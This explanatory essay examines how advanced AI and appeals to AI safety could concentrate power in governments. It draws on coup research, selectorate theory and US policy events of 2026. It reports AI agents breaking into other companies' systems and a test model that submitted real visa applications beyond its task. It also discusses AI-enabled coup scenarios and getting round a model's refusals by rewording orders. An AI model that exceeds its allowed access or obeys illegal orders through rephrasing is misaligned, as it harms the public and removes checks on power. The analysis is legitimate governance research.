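# How advanced AI and appeals to safety could concentrate power in governments

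## What limits a government's leader, and where AI bears on those limits

Law and the need for other people's cooperation both limit what a head of government can do. Courts can strike down an order, a legislature can refuse money, voters can choose somebody else, and in a federation the states or provinces keep powers of their own. A leader also needs police officers to make arrests, officials to collect taxes, people with incomes to tax, and soldiers to fight wars, and any of these people may refuse. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken both limits. If machines did the work of officials, soldiers and employees, a leader would depend on fewer people who could refuse. The dangers of AI, real or exaggerated, also give governments a reason to ask for new powers.

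Both possibilities favour the executive, meaning the head of government or state and the departments, police and armed forces that answer to that person. Courts and legislatures mostly rely on the executive to carry out their decisions.

### Formal and practical limits

Formal limits are those that a constitution or statute sets, and they do not enforce themselves. A judge who rules against a president does not command the police, so the ruling takes effect only if officials follow the judge. This makes formal and practical limits hard to separate in real cases. A civil servant who refuses an unlawful instruction, for example, is both upholding a statute and withholding labour. The Democratic Erosion (2021) codebook, written for a dataset of events that weaken or defend democracies, puts civil service resistance in the same category as checks by courts, legislatures and regional governments.

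The idea that rulers depend on other people for their power is old. In the early 1550s a French student, Étienne de la Boétie, denied in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* that guards and weapons keep a tyrant safe. He claimed that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than escaped danger with their help. In his account, a chain of people with something to gain keeps the tyrant in power. Five or six people have direct access to the ruler, six hundred profit under the six, six thousand run provinces and finances under the six hundred, and so on down to a great part of the population. Nearly two centuries later, David Hume reached a similar conclusion in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that because force is always on the side of the governed, governors have only opinion to support them. An emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he still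 had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

Gene Sharp, the American theorist of nonviolent resistance, turned this into a theory of how subjects can bring a regime down. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who obey or assist, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, even punishment, since somebody has to inflict it. He adds that more detailed control requires more help. But disobedience achieves little unless it is widespread, outlasts repression, and has independent bodies through which people can act together, such as unions, churches, parties or local governments. Where a ruler has broken those bodies, subjects face the state individually, and Sharp associates this with tyranny.

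In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who studies AI and political power at the research institute Forethought, recalls a military takeover in Ghana that ended with a return to more democratic government. He says this happened because discontent had spread through so many parts of society, and the country could not run well without them.

The review *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* points out that Sharp's notion of consent includes passive acquiescence as well as active support. By that definition, any regime that survives has its subjects' consent, so the theory cannot predict which regimes will fall. A useful account has to identify whose cooperation a leader needs and explain what keeps those people loyal.

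Selectorate theory starts from two groups (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001, *Political Competition and Economic Growth*). The selectorate is everyone who has some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for his successor consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, so the selectorate was huge, but the winning coalition consisted only of the Republican Guard and Hussein's kinsmen.

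The theory depends mainly on the ratio of coalition size (W) to selectorate size (S). If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters out of a selectorate of one million, and a challenger would fill the coalition more or less at random, a supporter who defects has about one chance in a thousand of a place under the new ruler. Where W is half of S, as it roughly is in a democracy, the chance is about one in two. Supporters in the first system therefore stay loyal to the incumbent even when he governs badly, and he can keep them with private favours because there are few of them to reward. A democratic leader has too many supporters to win over this way and has to offer policies that benefit people generally. A leader who cared only about staying in office would therefore choose a small coalition and a large selectorate, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues observe.

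The statistics behind the theory are weaker than its logic. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) re-ran the regressions from the 2003 book that set the theory out in full. Those regressions were meant to show that coalition size matters even after accounting for democracy, but the two measures overlap heavily, and the method credited all of the overlap to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone included democracy in the equations properly, 33 of the 70 reported results failed, 28 by losing statistical significance and five by changing sign. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* also questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" mean much in autocracies where formal institutions have little influence. The theory is probably most useful as a vocabulary for asking whom a ruler cannot do without. It also corrects a hopeful reading of la Boétie and Sharp. Hussein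 depended on other people too, but that protected hardly anyone outside their circle.

### Coup, backsliding and tyranny

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 kept him out of power for three days, so their attempt counts as a failure.

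That definition leaves out leaders already in office who seize powers their constitutions deny them. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls such seizures executive coups. In Peru in 1992, Alberto Fujimori, a freely elected president, suspended the constitution and in a single move took the powers it had denied him. The distinction matters for AI because a sitting head of government could carry out an AI-enabled coup as easily as a general could. In such a coup, a small group seizes power illegitimately, relying on AI systems where it once needed human supporters.

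Backsliding is the gradual removal of checks on power by leaders who took office lawfully. (Bermeo uses the word more broadly, to include coups, and calls the gradual form "executive aggrandizement".) Her fullest example is Turkey. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and larger shares of the vote in 2007 and 2011, and it used its strength in parliament to change the law piece by piece. In 2004, a new penal code exposed journalists to prosecution for discussing subjects the authorities deemed controversial. A 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister direct power over appointments to the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Because each step had a vote or a statute behind it, opponents had no obvious moment to resist.

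Tyranny, meaning rule without effective legal or political limits, can come from a sudden seizure of power or from a series of lawful steps. Davidson's example of the slow path is Venezuela. It was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers called it authoritarian, and nobody can name the day it changed.

In established democracies, leaders have been more likely to expand their power gradually than to seize it in an executive coup. Bermeo counts five executive coups in the 1990s but only one in a democracy, Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Whether AI would change that balance is disputed.

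### Two routes to a stronger executive

One way AI could weaken these limits is by replacing the people a leader relies on. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from la Boétie's point that even dictators rely on others, and that this reliance spreads power through society. Sufficiently capable AI would remove that reliance. A head of state could staff ministries and armed forces with AI systems that have a singular loyalty, meaning they are openly designed to obey one leader above law or institution. Strikes would lose their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. A government that drew its income from automated production might also resemble a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and depends little on taxing its citizens' work. In the terms of selectorate theory, the winning coalition (W) would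 shrink towards the handful of people who control the machines.

The few engineers and commanders on whom the leader still depends could turn on him, as the emperors' archers did, and they might even hold more leverage than a large bureaucracy. Forethought replies that a ruler could in time replace them as well, which would make the position more secure than any earlier dictator's. The outcome therefore depends largely on how complete the replacement is, since a state that automates nine-tenths of its police still needs the last tenth. It also depends on what designers build. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, and it anticipates pressure to make them follow the law.

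The other route is through consent. A leader who still needs people has to give them reasons to cooperate. Davidson argues that would-be autocrats cannot grab power too brazenly, because they need a justification that supporters can rally behind. The dangers of AI provide a good one. A legislature that believes a new model could help somebody build a biological weapon may let the government inspect it, restrict who uses it or forbid its release. The belief may be correct and the powers justified, but emergency powers have a record of outlasting the emergency. This route relies on what Hume called opinion of interest, people's sense that they gain from being governed, and it requires only a credible danger, not AI that can replace people.

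These routes can combine, as they do in one of Forethought's scenarios. Because tension is rising between two rival powers, military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace human soldiers, and they are under great pressure to deploy them fast. The head of state argues that the robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. When he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out, and the soldiers who might have refused have already been replaced.

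The justification in that story is security. In a safety framing, officials defend a measure by citing harm that AI systems could do to the public, such as by helping an amateur make a pathogen or escaping their operators' control. In a security framing, they cite threats to the state, such as foreign rivals or unreliable suppliers. Officials can use either framing for the same measure. For example, they could justify restricting access to a powerful model by saying that criminals might misuse it or that a rival's spies might steal it.

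People who argue about AI and state power often confuse appeals to AI safety with appeals to state security, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. Outside researchers can test a claim about what a model does if they have access to the model, but a claim about a foreign threat usually rests on intelligence that the executive can withhold. Powell and Thyne left alleged coup plots out of their dataset partly because governments have an incentive to invent or exaggerate them to justify repression. That is a reason to distrust some appeals to state security, but it tells us little about whether a law requiring developers to test their models would also be used to justify repression. The confusion can also help a government when public concern about dangerous models builds support for a measure whose real purpose is to discipline a supplier.

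### What today's systems can do

Governments can already use the consent route, since they can cite the dangers of AI whatever the technology turns out to do. They can also partly use the replacement route, through surveillance. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an opinion essay from Georgetown University, describes facial recognition tools, including Clearview AI and Mobile Fortify, that authorities have used to identify and punish protesters. It also describes software that combines government records with commercial data. Such tools reduce the number of people needed to watch a population, but officers are still needed to act on what the tools find.

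The larger claims depend on much more advanced technology. Forethought describes AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and robots that can fully replace human soldiers. In April 2025, it said that all its risk factors required systems far more advanced than those available then.

Researchers disagree about whether and when AI will surpass human experts, though Forethought noted that many of them, and many industry leaders, thought it plausible within five or ten years. Even if it does, a leader could not rely on singularly loyal AI until ministries and armed forces had put it to work in place of people. A leader who meant to rule without other people's cooperation would need AI that could both run a tax office and hold a city against its inhabitants, and skill at persuasion or hacking would not show that it could do either.

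## Why advanced AI pushes decisions toward the executive

A head of government can gain authority from AI long before AI could do the work of a ministry. Someone has to decide who may use a dangerous model, how to respond to a rival's progress, and what to do when a system escapes from a test. These decisions tend to fall to the executive for four reasons: states compete with each other, events move faster than legislation, information about dangerous capabilities is kept secret, and legislatures and courts are short of technical expertise.

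### Rivalry, speed, secrecy and expertise

Rivalry starts with the belief that whichever state builds the most capable AI first will dominate the others. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," President Donald Trump said in September 2026, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and he doubted there would be a second place. Authority then moves to the president as commander-in-chief, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, because they already handle foreign threats and hold most of the intelligence about them.

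Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors in an interview that October. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that he also cited the arrest of an OpenAI employee as evidence of how far people would go to supplant American leadership. Prosecutors accuse the employee of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. Clayton did not say that a foreign state was behind it.

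A legislature can slow a race by refusing to pay for it, and rival governments can agree to limits that each can verify. But legislators may share the fear that drives the race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China urged it to fund a programme to acquire AI as generally capable as people, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites that recommendation as a sign that the idea was gaining influence.

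Speed matters because a legislature may need months to pass a law, while an AI system can do damage in hours. Paul Christiano, who led safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, expects capabilities to grow much faster within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) introduces lectures in which he warns that a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. This is one researcher's forecast, but legislators who find it credible would want an official who can act overnight.

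A panel of experts in California has proposed such an official. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel recommended in November that state officials be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI system if its developer refuses to contain it. The panel also wanted developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Legislators could not propose a bill on either idea until they returned on 7 December.

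A legislature can keep some control over emergencies by writing the rules beforehand. It can define what triggers a shutdown, name the official who may order one, and let the developer challenge the order in court. A legislature can also move faster than the executive. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed dozens of bills the state legislature had passed on AI and its effects, whereas Trump's AI task force, set up the following month, had 120 days just to write recommendations.

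Developers and officials tell few people how a model finds software flaws, and with good reason, since a full account could help attackers. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had broken into, and developers that chose to disclose them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent external investigation.

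Whoever receives the reports gains authority, because they can choose what legislators and the public learn. A law that requires developers to report only to an executive agency would therefore help the government learn what developers know, but would widen the executive's information advantage over the legislature. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that people will deal with AI harms more easily if they work from a shared factual record. Legislators can move toward such a record by requiring reports to more than one body and protecting people who speak out. California's panel would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

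Expertise is scarce because most people who can judge a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) work for developers, government agencies or a few auditing groups. They often move between these employers. Christiano, for example, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and still advises the agency he left. A judge or legislator without technical staff has little basis for challenging an agency's evaluation, so the agency's view tends to prevail. Even in California, where the legislature has passed more AI bills than any other state's, the governor, rather than the legislature, assembled the expert panel.

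This pressure is probably the easiest to relieve, because legislators can hire their own specialists and question outside ones. But outside experts have interests too. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The panel suggested that state officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire them. Auditors would then no longer depend on their clients' goodwill, but the executive could choose who examines whom unless the legislature set the method of assignment.

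### Exclusive access

These pressures matter more if only a few people can use the most capable AI systems, a situation called exclusive access. One cause is cost. Katzke and Futerman expect that only rich states that control AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could support the first project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks.

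Another cause is restricted release. A developer has each new system before anyone else can use it, and may decide not to release it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) think companies may increasingly hold back their best systems to stay ahead of competitors, and may never sell some of them. They acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use AI internally.

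Automated AI research could widen the gap. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a company whose AI does their work can use each system to build the next, so the company in front pulls further ahead. Stix and colleagues call this a "winner takes all" dynamic. When they wrote, the evidence for it came mostly from programming, such as Google's use of AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. Writing code is very different from directing research, but California's panel took the prospect seriously enough to recommend that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

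Government officials can join this small group by buying access, taking over a developer, or examining models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Trump's June 2026 order invites officials to examine models for up to 30 days before release. Early access becomes dangerous when the restricted system is far better than anything others can use, and stays so long enough for its users to act on the advantage. For example, officials with the only system able to find hidden flaws in most software could read an opposition party's messages, and the party would have no comparable system to defend itself.

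Competition among AI companies can reduce the executive's advantage. If several companies have models of similar strength, a court, newspaper or legislature can obtain one nearly as good as the executive's. But wider release can also spread dangerous capabilities, and Clayton has warned that people can use open-source models for "nefarious" purposes. Giving the legislature's investigators and the courts' technical advisers the same access as the executive, without making the model generally available, would partly address this problem.

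### One national AI project

A single government-led project would make exclusive access a matter of policy. Its supporters have serious reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects ASI to give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Anyone who believes that will not want a rival to have it first. A government might also be better than a company at preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If domestic developers stopped competing, they would not have to shorten their safety tests to beat each other. Supporters can also argue that voters have at least some influence over a government but almost none over a private company.

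*The Manhattan Trap* critiques the race to build ASI using the racers' own assumptions. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They then identify three dangers that a racing state would have to survive one after another.

One danger is war. Artificial superintelligence could give the United States a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that country's ability to retaliate. China or Russia would then have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States finished building it, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the conflict limited. They could instead steal the technology, as Soviet spies did with the Manhattan Project. If the United States failed to keep spies out, it would lose much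 of its lead, but keeping them out would give its rivals more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that the racers' assumptions imply a higher risk. To outpace every other military and every other AI system, ASI would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Competition would also pull researchers away from that work.

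Even if the project avoided both, the company, project leader or security officials in charge of the system would have an overwhelming advantage over everyone else in their country, which would make a successful coup far more likely. A race would make this harder to prevent because officials would have to build the system quickly and in secret. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States could lose the liberal democracy it was trying to defend even if it won the race.

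They deny that a race is inevitable, because they see a trust dilemma where others see a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustrative game, two states receive 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone receives 2 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is therefore the better choice only if the rival races, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it is better whatever the rival does. A state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The conclusion depends on the payoffs, however. If each state received 3 instead of 10 when both held back, the threshold would rise to one in two.

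The argument then depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman believe they can, partly because an ASI project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would have few ties to the wider economy. That is doubtful while frontier companies sell their models to ordinary businesses, because an inspector would have to distinguish ASI work from civilian work in the same data centre.

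Their argument is also weaker against a national project meant to improve security or slow development, since such a project need not be part of a race. But the warning about domestic power requires fewer assumptions than the rest of the argument. Even if an AI system gave no decisive advantage over China, it could still give the people who control it a decisive advantage over judges, legislators and citizens, who have no nuclear deterrent.

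If a government did build such a project, designers could put safeguards in both the AI system and the organisation around it. Katzke and Futerman want any ASI to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. They also want it to answer to democratic institutions, though they doubt anyone could arrange this during a race.

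Stix and colleagues offer more practical measures, designed for companies. Before staff use a powerful system internally, the developer would test it for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its designers did not intend. Written rules would set out who may use the system and for what, with higher levels of access only for those who need them. A dedicated team would monitor use, and an oversight board would supervise deployment decisions. The developer would also give government agencies documents on the system's abilities and safeguards. Stix and colleagues note that their concerns would remain if companies merged with a government project.

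One of these measures, reporting to a government agency, would lose much of its value in a national project. The agency is an outsider when a company reports to it, but in a national project the executive would be reporting to itself. The reports would therefore have to go to a legislative committee, a court or an inspector whom the president could not dismiss. Those bodies would also need technical staff, which they often lack.

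Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that a race can lower the standard a system must meet before a government uses it. Engineers judge nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems against risk thresholds, limits on how much risk a society will accept, and the earliest of these date from the Cold War. Khlaaf and Myers West claim that AI companies and AI safety organisations have promoted looser tolerances by appealing to an arms race and to speculative existential risks. In their account, vague new terms and tests have replaced established safety methods, and armed forces adopt AI sooner and with less assurance that it works. They argue that the people who build the technology end up deciding how much risk to human life is acceptable, a question that should be decided democratically.

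Their criticism applies best to people who cite the risk of catastrophe as a reason to build first, and poorly to Katzke and Futerman, who cite it as a reason not to race. But it still shows that an appeal to safety can weaken protections as well as add powers.

### The United States from September 2026

Events in the United States are an early test of whether an executive will use these pressures to expand its power. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The administration could then have asked Congress for emergency powers or claimed them under existing law.

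Instead, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Several others attended but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Alex Karp of Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

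In the one-page Accord, the companies promise four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

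The signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and add that it may make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations over time. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

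On the same day, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition. A new definition could matter if it changed which systems a rule covers, but early signs suggest that it has not. In October, the Marine Corps told its staff that the new term covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI, and that rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use have not changed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The renamed Pentagon office has a new logo but kept its existing programmes.

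The Super Intelligence Force is harder to classify. Trump announced this task force on 4 October and put Clayton in charge. Its three vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, an under secretary at the Pentagon and the director of the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. RedState, a conservative outlet, reports in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that the group commissioned a study from the president's science advisers at its first meeting. The study will cover cybersecurity, biological and dual-use risks, and the control of models. The task force's own recommendations are due in February 2027.

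The Force began giving instructions well before then. In October Anthropic disclosed that, during a test, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Nobody processed them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. As Hoefer recounts, the Force responded that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm. It then chose Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary and one of its vice chairs, to design the reporting process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents.

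The Force told developers that they must disclose incidents, even though its charter leaves open whether the law should require them to notify the government of breaches. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying in an interview that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat". But police officers enforce laws that a legislature has passed, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress.

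The Justice Department does have enforcement powers, and it organised them around the same programme. Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force by memorandum on 13 October. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its functions include coordinating criminal and civil cases, recommending enforcement priorities and serving as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It will also develop guidance on how prosecutors evaluate companies' compliance measures. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI-related investigation and before they bring charges. They can skip this step in an emergency, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

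This arrangement gives a few political appointees an earlier view of AI cases across the country and a better chance to influence them, though it creates no new crime or penalty. An innocent explanation is that it could help keep prosecutors in different offices from duplicating work or taking conflicting positions on unfamiliar technology. But it would also help an administration that wanted to go easy on a friendly company or hard on a critic.

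The Accord still rested on promises in December, but they were firmer than September's and had deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

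So the administration declined to use formal power over how companies build and test AI, which counts against the claim that leaders always turn a technological scare into new legal authority. It did centralise authority the executive already had. Most of the new arrangement is also not set out in statute, which is a drawback because a statute can say which incidents companies must report, who reads the reports and how a company may appeal. Without one, much depends on a company's relationship with the president. The signatories have reasons to comply even where no law obliges them. Some want federal contracts, and Anthropic had already been through a dispute with the Pentagon. But companies can abandon voluntary commitments, and a president can stop asking about them.

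Congress could still step in. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a piece openly hostile to the administration, expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to investigate the companies' dealings with the president. States can act too. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, and Newsom's panel proposed a power to order shutdowns that would be stronger than any power in the Accord. State executive officials would hold it, but California's legislators would have to pass a law creating it and could set limits in that law.

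## Replacing officials and soldiers who can refuse orders

A leader who gives an illegal order needs people to carry it out. Suppose a president tells the treasury to withhold disaster relief from cities that voted for the opposition. A government lawyer can refuse to approve the order, and the president then has to find someone else. A payments clerk can take weeks over the paperwork, which gives the cities time to go to court and judges time to act. Someone can leak the memo to a newspaper or a legislator, or a senior official can resign and say why, so that outsiders learn about the order and can try to stop it.

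Leaders also lose control through ordinary confusion. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, describes in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) American civil servants who slow down directives, misinterpret guidance, quietly resist, or do not know what the president wants. He quotes President Harry Truman's prediction that his successor, General Dwight Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein concludes that the real constraint on presidents has always been practical, not constitutional.

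AI that did officials' work could remove both the confusion and the resistance. Government would also carry out lawful policies faster, so the risk depends largely on how the AI responds to illegal orders.

### Why soldiers obey or refuse

Soldiers decide whether to obey partly by guessing what other soldiers will do. This is the central idea of Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a book on military coups that Davidson summarises on AXRP. Soldiers do not want a bloody fight within their own army, so most want to be on the winning side of a power struggle. A government can therefore survive even if its soldiers dislike it. Each soldier expects the others to arrest anyone who moves against it, and they probably would, because each expects the rest to do their duty.

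Plotters therefore have to convince the armed forces that the coup has already succeeded. They seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, then occupy important buildings to make the claim credible. Sometimes they call the commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone present has agreed. If nobody objects, each commander becomes more convinced that the others support the coup. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the other soldiers preferred the old government, provided those soldiers did not know how many others felt the same.

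Soldiers' ability to refuse orders also protects established democracies. Davidson says American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their comrades to oppose it too, so a president who attempted an executive coup could not count on much help from them.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) studied the problem from the protesters' side. It compared violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments and found that campaigns were more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Some of those defections may have been a result of the campaign's success rather than a cause, since soldiers who want to be on the winning side will desert a government that is already falling. But both books suggest that a leader can quickly lose control of the armed forces once soldiers stop expecting each other to obey.

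### Two hundred people or two hundred copies

The more people an illegal order passes through, the more likely it is that somebody will refuse or report it. Suppose each of n people does so independently with probability p. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, this chance is about 98% for 200 people but only 18% for ten. A leader who needs only ten people is therefore much less likely to be refused or reported, even if the ten are no more loyal than the 200.

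The formula describes leaks better than refusals, because a single leak can expose a plan, but a commander can usually replace one soldier who will not fire. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but p falls for all of Singh's soldiers at once when they believe that their comrades have joined the plotters.

Copies of one AI model are even less independent of one another than soldiers are. They share the same training, so copies that receive the same order and background instructions will tend to give the same answer. If they always agreed, adding more copies would not make a refusal more likely.

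| Who receives the order (2% refusal rate) | Chance that at least one refuses | Chance that all refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 200 independent people | 98% | Almost zero |
| 200 copies of one model that always agree | 2% | 2% |
| 40 copies each of five independent models | 10% | Almost zero |

In every row, four of the 200 refuse on average. People's refusals are spread out, so at least one witness nearly always objects, but the 200 copies of a single model either all refuse or all comply.

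Relying on copies of one model can also work against the leader, because the copies tend to respond to an order in the same way. If the model refused such orders 98% of the time, the leader would usually have nobody to carry them out. Among 200 people with the same refusal rate, about four would obey, and the leader could look for them. Copies are therefore safer than a human workforce if the model is well trained and more dangerous if it is badly trained, so the outcome depends heavily on the few people who train the model and write its instructions.

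Real copies would not always agree, because they would see different parts of a task and receive orders in different words. A leader could exploit this by rewording a refused order and trying again. If a model refused 95% of the time, and each new wording gave it an independent chance to comply, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. A human official could report the order after any of those attempts, but a model will not report it unless someone has designed it to. Otherwise, the attempts come to light only if someone reads the logs. Forethought recommends that developers review logs across many sessions, since some misuse is hard to recognise in a single conversation.

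### Loyalty in the civil service and the armed forces

A leader has to earn and keep the allegiance of a handpicked staff. An AI system's exclusive loyalty to a leader is different because the people who train and instruct the system can set what it obeys.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces AI systems for the whole executive branch. He demands that they put his directives first and include only minimal checks on whether an action is legal. Newspapers protest and officials resign, but the president pushes ahead and the systems take over the officials' work. The courts, also under pressure from him, allow it. Forethought worries most about bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions, where replacing the staff would remove the check.

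Even a president who is not planning a coup has everyday reasons to want a workforce that follows orders, and has real authority to give them. It is hard to specify when that authority ends, because laws, professional norms, moral principles and instructions often conflict. Designers would have to decide how much legal risk a system should take on, and what it should do in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities disagree about what the law is.

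Armed forces have so far mostly avoided deciding whether machines should refuse illegal orders by leaving legal judgements to people. Forethought wrote in 2025 that military AI systems followed instructions and human operators were responsible for using them legally. Removing the operator would mean building a machine that either sometimes refuses its commander or never does. Commanders may not trust a machine to decide when to refuse, particularly when the law is complicated. Davidson adds that under current American law it might be legal to program military robots simply to obey the commander-in-chief.

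In a crisis, these decisions would get less scrutiny. If war threatens, officials can dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative compared with the threat from the enemy. Forethought expects civilian emergencies to have a similar effect. During a pandemic, a natural disaster or a period of political unrest, a head of state could use emergency powers to deploy AI across government with little oversight from the legislature or the courts. After the emergency, the officials who used to do the work might no longer be there.

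### The unitary artificial executive

A president could also use AI to control officials without replacing them. Rozenshtein connects this to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who exercises it. The Supreme Court has increasingly accepted the theory, mostly in cases about whom the president may dismiss. But nearly three million people work in the executive branch, and no president could supervise them all, even with the power to fire every one.

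Rozenshtein thinks AI could supply that supervision. Staff would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check whether memos and recommendations across government match the president's priorities. Even the most diligent president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could also produce a presidential "opinion" on wetlands permits or the labelling of organic food. The president would occasionally check a sample of its decisions. Rozenshtein calls the result the "unitary artificial executive" and believes it could be built with today's tools or those of the next few years.

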